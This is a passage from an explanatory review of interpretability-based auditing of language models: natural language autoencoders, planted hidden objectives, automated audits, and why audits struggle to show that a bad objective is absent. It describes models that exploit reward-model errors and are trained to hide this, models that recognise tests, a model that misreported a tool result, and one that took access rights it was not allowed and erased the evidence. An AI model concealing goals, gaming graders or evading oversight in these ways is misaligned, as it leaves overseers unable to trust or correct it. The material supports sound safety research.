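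An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions, which brought the variance explained to about 0.3–0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for explanations that led to good reconstructions, with a penalty for drifting too far from its initial style, and this raised the variance explained to 0.6–0.8. The remaining unexplained variance matters most when trying to show that a concept is absent.

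### Why a good reconstruction doesn't make the text true

The loss measures how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original, not whether the text is true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "sailing" whenever an activation represented cooking. The reconstructor could learn to turn "sailing" back into the cooking activation, and the loss would be as low as with a true description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general objection that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

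There are still some reasons to expect the explanations to be true. Training starts from sensible descriptions, and the reconstructor is a language model that already represents the normal meanings of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the explanations carried information in a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

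But the ordinary meaning of an NLA's explanation can also be false. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's best guesses, as is usual, and the other from statements that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the normal NLA explained 0.70 of the variance and the other 0.68, but only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims fitted the text, and only 0.7% of the other's. The normal NLA's figure had been 21% before reinforcement learning.

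Part of the reason may be that both NLAs usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which greatly helps reconstruction. An NLA that Zhang and Turner trained to describe only the end of the passage reached 0.67. In another experiment, they added the claim that Carthage must be destroyed to every starting description. The claim disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of training, because a sentence that is always the same doesn't help distinguish one activation from another. So training removes text that carries no information about the activation, but it can leave false text that does.

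*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more direct test of the same distinction. The explanations identified the true account in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives described other activations. When the alternatives were fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four false claims, the explanations identified the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

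### Invented details and how auditors allow for them

A passage in Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA's explanation of an activation from that passage correctly indicated that someone's real name was coming, but it suggested the wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Lek and colleagues checked four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of their assertions. The explanations were still informative enough that another model, given nothing else, could pick the true continuation of a passage from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

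It is unclear whether more training makes the inventions more frequent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly constant in Claude models, but Lek and colleagues found that it rose along with reconstruction quality in three open models.

Auditors at Anthropic look for themes and give less weight to single details. Zhang and Turner cite accuracy figures for Claude Opus 4.6 of 64% for claims about a text's theme, 28% for claims about particular people or things, and 24% for finer details. Claims that recur in the explanations of neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to tell whether a particular claim is true.

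Auditors then look for independent evidence. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. NLA explanations from well before the switch kept referring to the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later confirmed this by finding training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

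Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced invented claims by adding a second reward near the end of training. A judge model raised an explanation's score for true claims and lowered it for false ones. Using this reward throughout training made the explanations vague. The judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation. Claims about the model's inner state did not affect the score, so the new reward does not directly make statements about a goal more truthful. The accuracy figures for Opus 4.6 also cover only claims that someone can compare with the text.

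### Testing a reading of something nobody can observe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to close this gap for one kind of inner state, evaluation awareness. They took 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript and had a grader read the NLA's explanations of them. If any of the 50 explanations referred to a test or benchmark, they counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

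Because nobody can directly check what the model believed, the researchers tested the measure by changing conditions that should strengthen or weaken the belief and seeing whether the measure changed accordingly.

The first comparison was between real use and 16 tests, seven of alignment and nine of capability. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of the tests, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming, the measure flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

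Next, they steered the model, which means adding a vector to its activations while it runs. They computed the vector from the difference between a prompt stating that a test was under way and a matching prompt without that statement. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

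Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure is not calibrated. A figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and the choice to check 50 tokens rather than 10 or 500 was arbitrary. On a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested. The randomly chosen tokens mostly missed those remarks, and even explanations of neighboring tokens didn't reflect them. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

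The results also leave some room for a weaker interpretation, because an NLA that only recognized the style of benchmark questions would report more awareness on benchmarks and less after a realistic rewrite. The grader counted a reference to a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of hard science problems) as awareness, but a model can recognize that style without believing it is being tested now. Steering partly rules out this interpretation because it changes the activations directly, but it also partly shows that an NLA can report a vector that researchers have just inserted.

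Donnelly and colleagues built a model that gives researchers a known answer to check their interpretations against. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning. When the prompt said that this was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in less than 1% of answers on every benchmark in the comparison, so the model was responding to the idea of being tested.

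Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations, using probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best version of each method had a median score over four datasets of 0.66 for probes, 0.63 for activation oracles and 0.72 for the Jacobian lens. They conclude that none is reliable yet. They did not test NLAs. Scoring the methods against this sign also has a weakness, because the sign mostly followed exam-like questions and seldom appeared on safety tests. A method that correctly detected suspicion about a user's motives could therefore still score badly.

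### Editing the explanation

An NLA also allows a causal check. Researchers can edit an explanation, rebuild the activation from the edited text, and put the resulting change into the model. If the original explanation described something the model uses, this should alter the model's behavior.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the next one, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and gave both versions of the text to the reconstructor. The difference between the two outputs,

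Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text),

is the direction in which the edit should move the activation. They added it at that one token, scaled to a fraction α of the activation's own length:

new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house" instead. The steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as a line ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". This may be because the plan is spread over several tokens or matters more at another layer, or because the reconstruction is too rough. Replacing the activation outright with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

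The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may have made that word more likely regardless of what the model was planning. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt, where developers put their instructions, contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random vector. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the NLA had apparently found a belief about the reward that influenced the choice. However, the original behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

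### From an active concept to a goal

Suppose an NLA's explanations mention approval while the assistant is summarizing a contract with a hidden error. The assistant may be seeking approval, but the contract might also contain a clause about approvals. Or the assistant may be predicting how the reader will react, which it would need to do even if its only goal were to help.

The timing of a signal can rule out some interpretations. In one audit, testers gave Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 as the tool's result and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. Approval that appears only after the assistant has left out the error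 would be similarly weak evidence of a motive.

Even if a concept is active at the right time, a claim about a goal also implies that the behavior would change under certain conditions. If the assistant is after approval, it would have written a different summary for readers who approved of different things. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading activations helps predict such changes. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters in the code. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted from the original transcript whether such edits would change the behavior. It did no better with an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The NLA's outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior,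 but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

Most of these behaviors were simple mistakes or odd choices, and a model may represent a motive such as concealment more clearly. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable, but recommend treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive. Bazzani and Mossing think activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise. In that case, a better verbalizer wouldn't help, and researchers would have to intervene.

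In the contract example, researchers could edit the explanation to say that the reader approves of blunt criticism, then see whether the assistant reports the error. If it does, its beliefs about approval affect what it writes. But a helpful assistant might react the same way, because what readers approve of is a clue to what they want. The odd-number experiment is ambiguous in a similar way, because the model may have treated the reward formula as an instruction from the developer. To distinguish seeking approval from trying to help, researchers would have to change what the assistant believes about the reader's approval without changing what it believes the reader needs. They can edit the text to specify only that change, but the activation reconstructed from it may alter both beliefs.

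## How often do auditors find an objective that was planted?

Nobody knows the real goal of the assistant in the contract example, so nobody can check whether a reading of its activations is right. Researchers can instead plant an objective by deliberately training it into a model, then ask auditors who don't know the objective to find it. The share of audits that succeed measures how well the auditors' tools work, at least on planted objectives.

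### A model that exploits its graders

Marks and colleagues planted an objective very close to approval-seeking. Developers who train a model on human ratings usually train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the raters instead of having people rate every answer. The reward model makes errors of its own. Marks and colleagues set out to build an assistant that does whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when it knows that users wouldn't want it.

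The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to these documents, an Oxford study found that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors and held out the other five. They also taught it to hide its objective, partly by including the supposed error that reward models give lower scores to any response that admits to being influenced by such errors.

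A model could pick up 47 habits this way without having any objective behind them. But the finished model also exploited the five held-out errors, which had never earned it a reward, and new errors described in its prompt. When one of several news articles reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, the model sometimes added a needless code block to its answer to a question about a different article. It did so less when the article said that mathematicians or academic reviewers preferred such answers.

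Four teams then audited the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. To win, a team had to explain why the model ended poems with a stanza about the poem itself (one of the held-out errors) and list more than 90% of the errors. Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, in which about one document in 10,000 discussed the errors. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only prompt the model.

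| Team | Access | What led to the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Sparse autoencoder features and prefilled answers | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers and searches of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Never found it | More than 70 |

Team 1, a single researcher, solved the problem. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and examined almost 200 of the most active features. One responded to text about errors in reward models, and passages from the invented documents activated it most.

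Team 3 used a technique called prefilling, in which they wrote the opening of the model's answer and let the model continue. The opening was a private note about what the model should remember not to mention, and some of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when it found the documents through the name Carlos Mendoza, which the language model that wrote them had used repeatedly.

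### What interpretability added

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues later found that a much simpler method would have worked. They had a small, unrelated model rank the training documents by how similar in meaning they were to Team 1's sentence, and one of the invented documents came 20th. This method did not use the audited model, so it could not have revealed anything hidden in that model. The sparse autoencoder may likewise have only connected one text about misbehaving AI with others.

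The same kind of feature was also active while the model wrote a recipe with chocolate in it, whereas searching the data with such examples usually failed. Marks and colleagues also looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Of the 83 features active there in more than 90% of ordinary chats, two concerned errors in reward models. This suggests that the model represented these errors whatever the user asked, although the researchers got the idea of looking there only after noticing one of the features at that marker. They conclude that interpretability can help an audit in principle, but that showing it helps in practice would take more blind audits.

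### Automated audits of 56 models

Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the audit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior is subtly favoring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

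The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before any further training, the models trained on conversations confessed in response to about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents in response to about 51%. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. The milder method had them imitate answers with the confession removed. The stricter one also penalized confessions, and reduced the rates to about 1% and 2%.

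The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every combination of model and tool 16 times. With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found behaviors that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery, and usually missed those that need a particular trigger.

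Black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, worked best. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and collected the results. Having the audited model continue plain text outside the chat format raised success to 58.0%. Having it write the user's messages gave 53.2%, and prefilling its answers gave 51.6%. Without the helper model, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

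The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table shows the average change in success across five such tools, compared with chat alone.

| Planting method | Training against confession | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 points higher (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Milder | Roughly none |
| Documents | Stricter | 3.5 points lower |
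| Conversations | Stricter | 3.8 points lower |

A tool can lower the agent's success rate because the agent has to notice what matters in the tool's output and act on it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles. Another tool steered models toward honesty, and they often confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

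Some of this gap may close as agents improve, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards. A more lasting limitation is that most of the 14 behaviors are habits rather than goals, so an auditor can succeed by reporting that a model praises Anthropic's researchers, without learning what, if anything, the model is trying to achieve.

### An audit without the training data

The winning teams in the first study all found the objective through documents that described it. A real objective may have no such documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether an agent could identify the same model's objective using an NLA and conversation, without access to the training data. In earlier automated audits of this model, a sparse autoencoder had helped only when its own training data included the invented documents. This time, the researchers trained both the NLA and a sparse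 autoencoder on general text. However, the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the documents.

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the original game. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's explanations of the answer, which described the behavior as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual errors, such as the one about chocolate, but none for the general idea of a reward-model bias.

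A success rate of 13% is useful if auditors can recognize a success. Ten independent runs would give them about a 75% chance of at least one correct report, but they would then have to identify it without an answer key.

The choice of layer also helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through often produced text about particular errors but not reward models. Auditors facing an unknown objective wouldn't know which layer to use and would have to try several. The researchers also extended the earlier audits' grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals. This seems fair, since the old rules were designed around finding documents, but it makes the results harder to compare with the earlier ones.

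The NLA was less important when the agent could search the training data. When the agent had only the part of the data that contained the invented documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found them almost at once, and the NLA didn't help. When the agent had all the data, it did worse because it assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. The NLA helped in that case.

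### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Auditors who have a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces a method that subtracts the old weights from the new ones. Any such table of differences ΔW equals a sum of simple patterns, in order of size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. The method keeps only the first pattern, on the theory that a planted behavior is concentrated there. It did substantially better than earlier methods on the AuditBench models trained on documents, but little better than the baseline on those trained on conversations. A black-box method that exaggerates the differences between the two models' next-word probabilities performed about as well.

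An NLA can also detect what fine-tuning has added. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on several copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word. The verbalizer came from an NLA for the original model. In a stretch of text that was the same for every copy, it named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The difference must therefore have come from the activations.

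Comparisons of this kind need an earlier version of the model that lacks the objective. When researchers plant an objective, they have such a version, and almost nothing else changed between the two. But if an assistant learned to seek approval during its main training, the version from before that training would also differ in nearly everything that makes it an assistant, so the largest change in the weights might have nothing to do with approval.

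### How researchers know what they planted

Marks and colleagues point out that they could train particular behaviors into their model but could not directly control which objective it learned. They could tell they had succeeded only by seeing the model exploit the held-out errors and the new ones. They define having the objective as behaving in this consistent way. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise confirmed each of their 14 behaviors by setting up situations that should bring it out.

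The audits therefore show that the tools can find objectives that behavior also reveals. This holds even though the fourth team, which had no access to the weights or the data, failed. The objective was hard to find through behavior, but the team could have found it by asking the right question, because the model readily described the Oxford study to anyone who mentioned it.

Suppose researchers try to plant a goal that no feasible environment would reveal, such as seizing control of the rating process if a real opportunity ever arose. If the auditors don't find it, the researchers can't tell whether the auditors' tools missed the goal or the training failed to instill it. If the auditors do report it, they may have found only traces of the training documents.

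A model can also know about an objective without having it. After training on the invented documents, but before it was rewarded for exploiting the errors they described, Marks and colleagues' model believed the errors existed but exploited them no more than the original Claude 3.5 Haiku did. The NLA study, however, counted an audit as successful if it showed that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. Auditing the intermediate model in the same way would help to show whether the tools detect the objective or only knowledge of it.

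Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used a more precise answer key in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a secret rule based on up to four of ten listed facts. Some models also learned to explain the rule truthfully, some to explain it falsely, and the rest to give no explanation. An auditing agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

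This design addresses a confusion that can affect any such test. If an auditor could have learned the rule by asking, a white-box tool may seem to work without revealing anything new. Let I be the information, in nats, that the tool's output carries about the model's next decision, beyond what the ten decisions and any explanation already provide. Zhong and colleagues prove that

gain in the best achievable accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

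If the tool adds no information, it can't improve the predictions. In the experiments, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool when the model's explanations were truthful. When they were false or missing, tools that measure how strongly each fact affects the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Their output reflected which facts were in the question much more than which ones the model used. The same problem arises when a concept such as approval is active in an assistant that isn't seeking approval.

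Even when the objective was planted, Zhong and colleagues relied on behavior to determine the correct answer. They kept only models that followed the planted rule in more than 95% of validation cases, and they scored the auditors on how well they predicted further decisions of the same type.

### What could replace behavior as ground truth

Researchers can sometimes establish the truth from known facts about the situation. Bazzani and Mossing gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, excerpts from books published between 1700 and 1920 and asked which period they came from. The model usually answered more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the excerpts, so the NLA brought out knowledge that the model couldn't otherwise report. In another test, the model needed a tool that was broken. If it invented a result, the researchers knew the result was false and could check whether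 the NLA described it as fake. But knowing that a statement is false doesn't show why the model made it.

To establish causes, Bazzani and Mossing changed the model's input and ran it again. They showed it 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If the model chose the marked answer but gave a different one when they removed the mark, the mark had misled it. NLAs got better at identifying these cases during the first 100 rounds of training, but neither 400 more rounds nor several changes to the method helped much. This answer key is again based on behavior, although it concerns what the model would have done without the mark.

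Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that intervene on the network, because the result doesn't depend on the explanation being tested. In their example, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers believed that the model first identified the state as Texas. When they replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

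An intervention might also extend tests to situations that nobody can safely stage. Researchers could edit an assistant's activations so that it believes it has real control over its ratings, then watch what it does in a sealed environment. But they would have to assume that the edited state resembles the one the assistant would be in if it really had that control. This is a bridge assumption of the kind Liu describes, and it is hard to check because nobody can safely give the assistant that control.

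A more practical option is for researchers to plant a goal that affects behavior under only one condition, confirm it there, and forbid the auditors to test that condition or see any data that mentions it. The auditors then couldn't identify the goal from behavior, but the researchers would know what it was. If white-box tools succeeded across many such goals, that would be some reason to trust them on a goal that no one can identify from behavior. It would not be conclusive, because a goal that has never affected behavior may leave weaker traces in a network than one that training has repeatedly activated.

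### Do planted objectives resemble unplanned ones?

Even a perfect score on planted objectives would be of limited use if planted objectives were unusually easy to find. Marks and colleagues trained their model on explicit descriptions of its own objective, in a separate stage after its normal training. They expect real objectives to arise from a mixture of influences that may never be stated. But their model may have been unrealistically hard to audit in one respect, because they trained it to hide its objective.

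Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the planting method affects detection. They gave each small model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. White-box tools still detected the quirk much more easily in some models than in others.

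The most realistic of the seven methods mixed the quirk into the stage of original training where the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, rather than adding it afterward. This often made quirks harder to detect, though they were generally harder still to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues doubt that current models with planted quirks are valid stand-ins for models whose quirks arose naturally.

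Planting a behavior can also make a model unrealistically hard to read, according to Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) in *How to train your model organism*. They found that narrow training often damages a model's general abilities, and most researchers who plant behaviors don't fully check for this. Some models that had learned to answer only yes or no could no longer explain anything. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, those that kept more general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into likely next words (correlation 0.76). So a tool's success rate depends partly on how the researchers planted the behavior, and it isn't clear whether the rate would be higher or lower for unplanned objectives.

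Auditors have also found apparent motives that nobody planted. Bazzani and Mossing mention two cases from Anthropic's audits. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain access rights it wasn't supposed to have and then removed the evidence, and an NLA described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. These cases are more realistic than any planted objective, but auditors have no known objective to compare the NLA readings with. Mythos Preview's actions already suggested the motive, while Opus 4.8's output gave auditors no way to check the reading.

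## Can inspection show that a bad objective is absent?

Auditors of planted objectives succeed when they find one, but a developer about to release an assistant usually hopes there is no bad objective to find. Auditors can show that the assistant seeks approval by finding one clear case of a structure that makes it do so, but to rule this out they have to search everywhere such a structure could be, with tools that would detect it.

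### What an unsuccessful search is worth

Let s be the probability that an audit reports a bad objective when the model has one, and f the probability that it reports one when the model has none. Bayes' rule gives:

odds after a report = odds before × s ÷ f

odds after no report = odds before × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − f)

Suppose auditors start with a 10% chance that the assistant has a bad objective. Their audit detects such objectives 13% of the time, which is about how often agents with an NLA succeeded without the training data, and it gives a false alarm 1% of the time. If the audit reports a bad objective, the probability rises to 59%, but if it reports nothing, the probability falls only to 8.9%. The audit is therefore quite good for identifying a likely problem, but almost useless for showing that a bad objective is absent. If the detection rate were 99%, a clean result would lower the probability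 to about 0.1%.

Repeating a weak audit helps only if the misses are independent, and they often aren't. If a tool has no way to represent a certain kind of objective, it will miss that kind every time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the assistant's bad objective, if it has one, is of such a kind. Then the chance of a miss, 1 − s, can't fall below 0.2, and no number of clean audits can lower the 10% probability of a bad objective below about 2%. Auditors would also need to know the 20% figure, which they can estimate only from planted objectives.

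Current readings also leave part of a model's activity unexplained. NLA explanations account for only 60% to 80% of the variance in activations. Even a much higher figure wouldn't rule out a hidden objective, because variance explained is an average and a dangerous objective may be active very rarely. Suppose a concept is active at one token in 100,000, where it adds a vector whose squared length equals the average squared distance of activations from their mean. Omitting this concept would lower the variance explained by only 0.001 percentage points, so a reconstruction could explain 99.9% of the variance and still miss it. And if the concept becomes active only when the assistant could really take control of the process that rates it, it may never appear in the data that auditors use.

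If researchers understood nearly all of a network, they could rebuild it from only the parts they understood and deploy that version. Whatever the other parts had contained would no longer matter. However, the researchers would have to be sure that each part does only what its label says. A part labeled "the reader is in a hurry" has a numerical strength, and other parts of the network may use small differences in that strength for something the label doesn't mention. Even in the small Sokoban network, the channels that the researchers' main account left out affected how many levels the agent solved.

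Inspection is much better at refuting a claim of absence than at confirming one. Some developers try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, a process known as unlearning, and then check that it does badly on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked at individual neurons in models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The low scores alone would have suggested that the knowledge was gone. But finding no trace of it in the neurons wouldn't have shown that it was gone.

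### Interpretability as one layer among several

Neel Nanda runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies the computations inside trained networks. Nanda once hoped that researchers would reverse-engineer whole models, but had a more modest hope by July 2025. In an interview that month, Nanda told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that tools that pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful if other techniques filled the gaps. Taken literally, such tools would catch about 81% of what the model represents (0.9 × 0.9), and a bad objective could be in the other 19%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described the aim of understanding a model fully enough to be sure it contains no deception as "pretty narrow", and said that interpretability wouldn't solve safety by itself.

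A deceptive model can choose its words, but it probably can't fake its internal activity as easily. This is the usual argument for expecting more from interpretability. If it is right, white-box methods have an advantage over reading the model's answers, but they have serious problems of their own and may still be unreliable.

Networks seem to combine fairly clean mechanisms with very many small rules of thumb and special cases. Researchers who have explained the clean part don't know whether anything important is in the remainder. They can only guess that a complicated ability such as strategic deception needs a clean mechanism. They also can't measure how much they have left to explain, because nobody has a correct description of a large model to compare theirs with. A sufficiently capable model might also learn to compute in ways that make the tools give wrong results. More generally,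 people can seldom justify being very confident about a complicated property of a complicated system in situations they can't foresee.

This is a forecast, and some of the obstacles may turn out to be smaller than they looked. Shone and Dunlap, summarizing a companion study, report that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. Many researchers had thought for years that single neurons were nearly unreadable because each one took part in many unrelated concepts. But the same study found that a single fact depends on many neurons, so auditors who can read each neuron must still work out what the neurons do together. AI systems could do far more of this work than human researchers could, but it is hard to say how much difference that would make.

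A tool that misses a lot can still be valuable alongside others. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's answers misses 10% of serious misbehavior, and a probe on the model's activations misses 50%. If the misses are independent, both tools miss the same 5% of cases, so adding the probe halves the number that get through. If the probe fails on everything the monitor misses, it adds nothing. The probe's value therefore depends on whether its mistakes differ from the monitor's, as well as on how many it makes. Probes also use little enough compute to run all the time, and can trigger a slower, more careful check when something looks wrong.

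White-box methods can also improve a behavioral test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%, which showed that the 0% result was misleading. If the rate had stayed at 0% after the edit, that would not have shown the result was correct, because the model might still have had some other way of recognizing a test.

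### When two mechanisms give the same output

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has asked whether inspection could fail even if researchers missed nothing. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers an AI system that predicts what its sensors will show and chooses actions that lead to good-looking readings. The predicted readings may look good because things would go well or because the action would tamper with the sensors. These mechanisms are clearly different, but ARC asks whether some efficient procedure can always tell which one is behind a particular prediction.

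Its best candidate for a hard case comes from number theory. The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a whole number n is prime. You pick a smaller number a, called the base, and compute the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. The number n passes if the remainder is a. For n = 7 and a = 2, 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 2, so 7 passes. For n = 15 and a = 2, 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves a remainder of 8, so 15 fails and can't be prime. Every prime passes for every base, and most other numbers fail once you try a few bases.

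The number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 isn't prime, but it passes anyway. To see why, take any base a that shares no factor with 561. A theorem of Fermat's says that if a prime p doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Any power of aᵖ⁻¹ then leaves a remainder of 1 too. It happens that 560 is a multiple of p − 1 for all three prime factors of 561:

| Prime factor p | p − 1 | 560 as a multiple of p − 1 |
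|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 × 280 |
| 11 | 10 | 10 × 56 |
| 17 | 16 | 16 × 35 |

So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, by 11 and by 17, and therefore also when divided by 561. Multiplying by a once more gives a remainder of a for a⁵⁶¹, and 561 passes. (Bases that do share a factor with 561 also pass this version of the test.)

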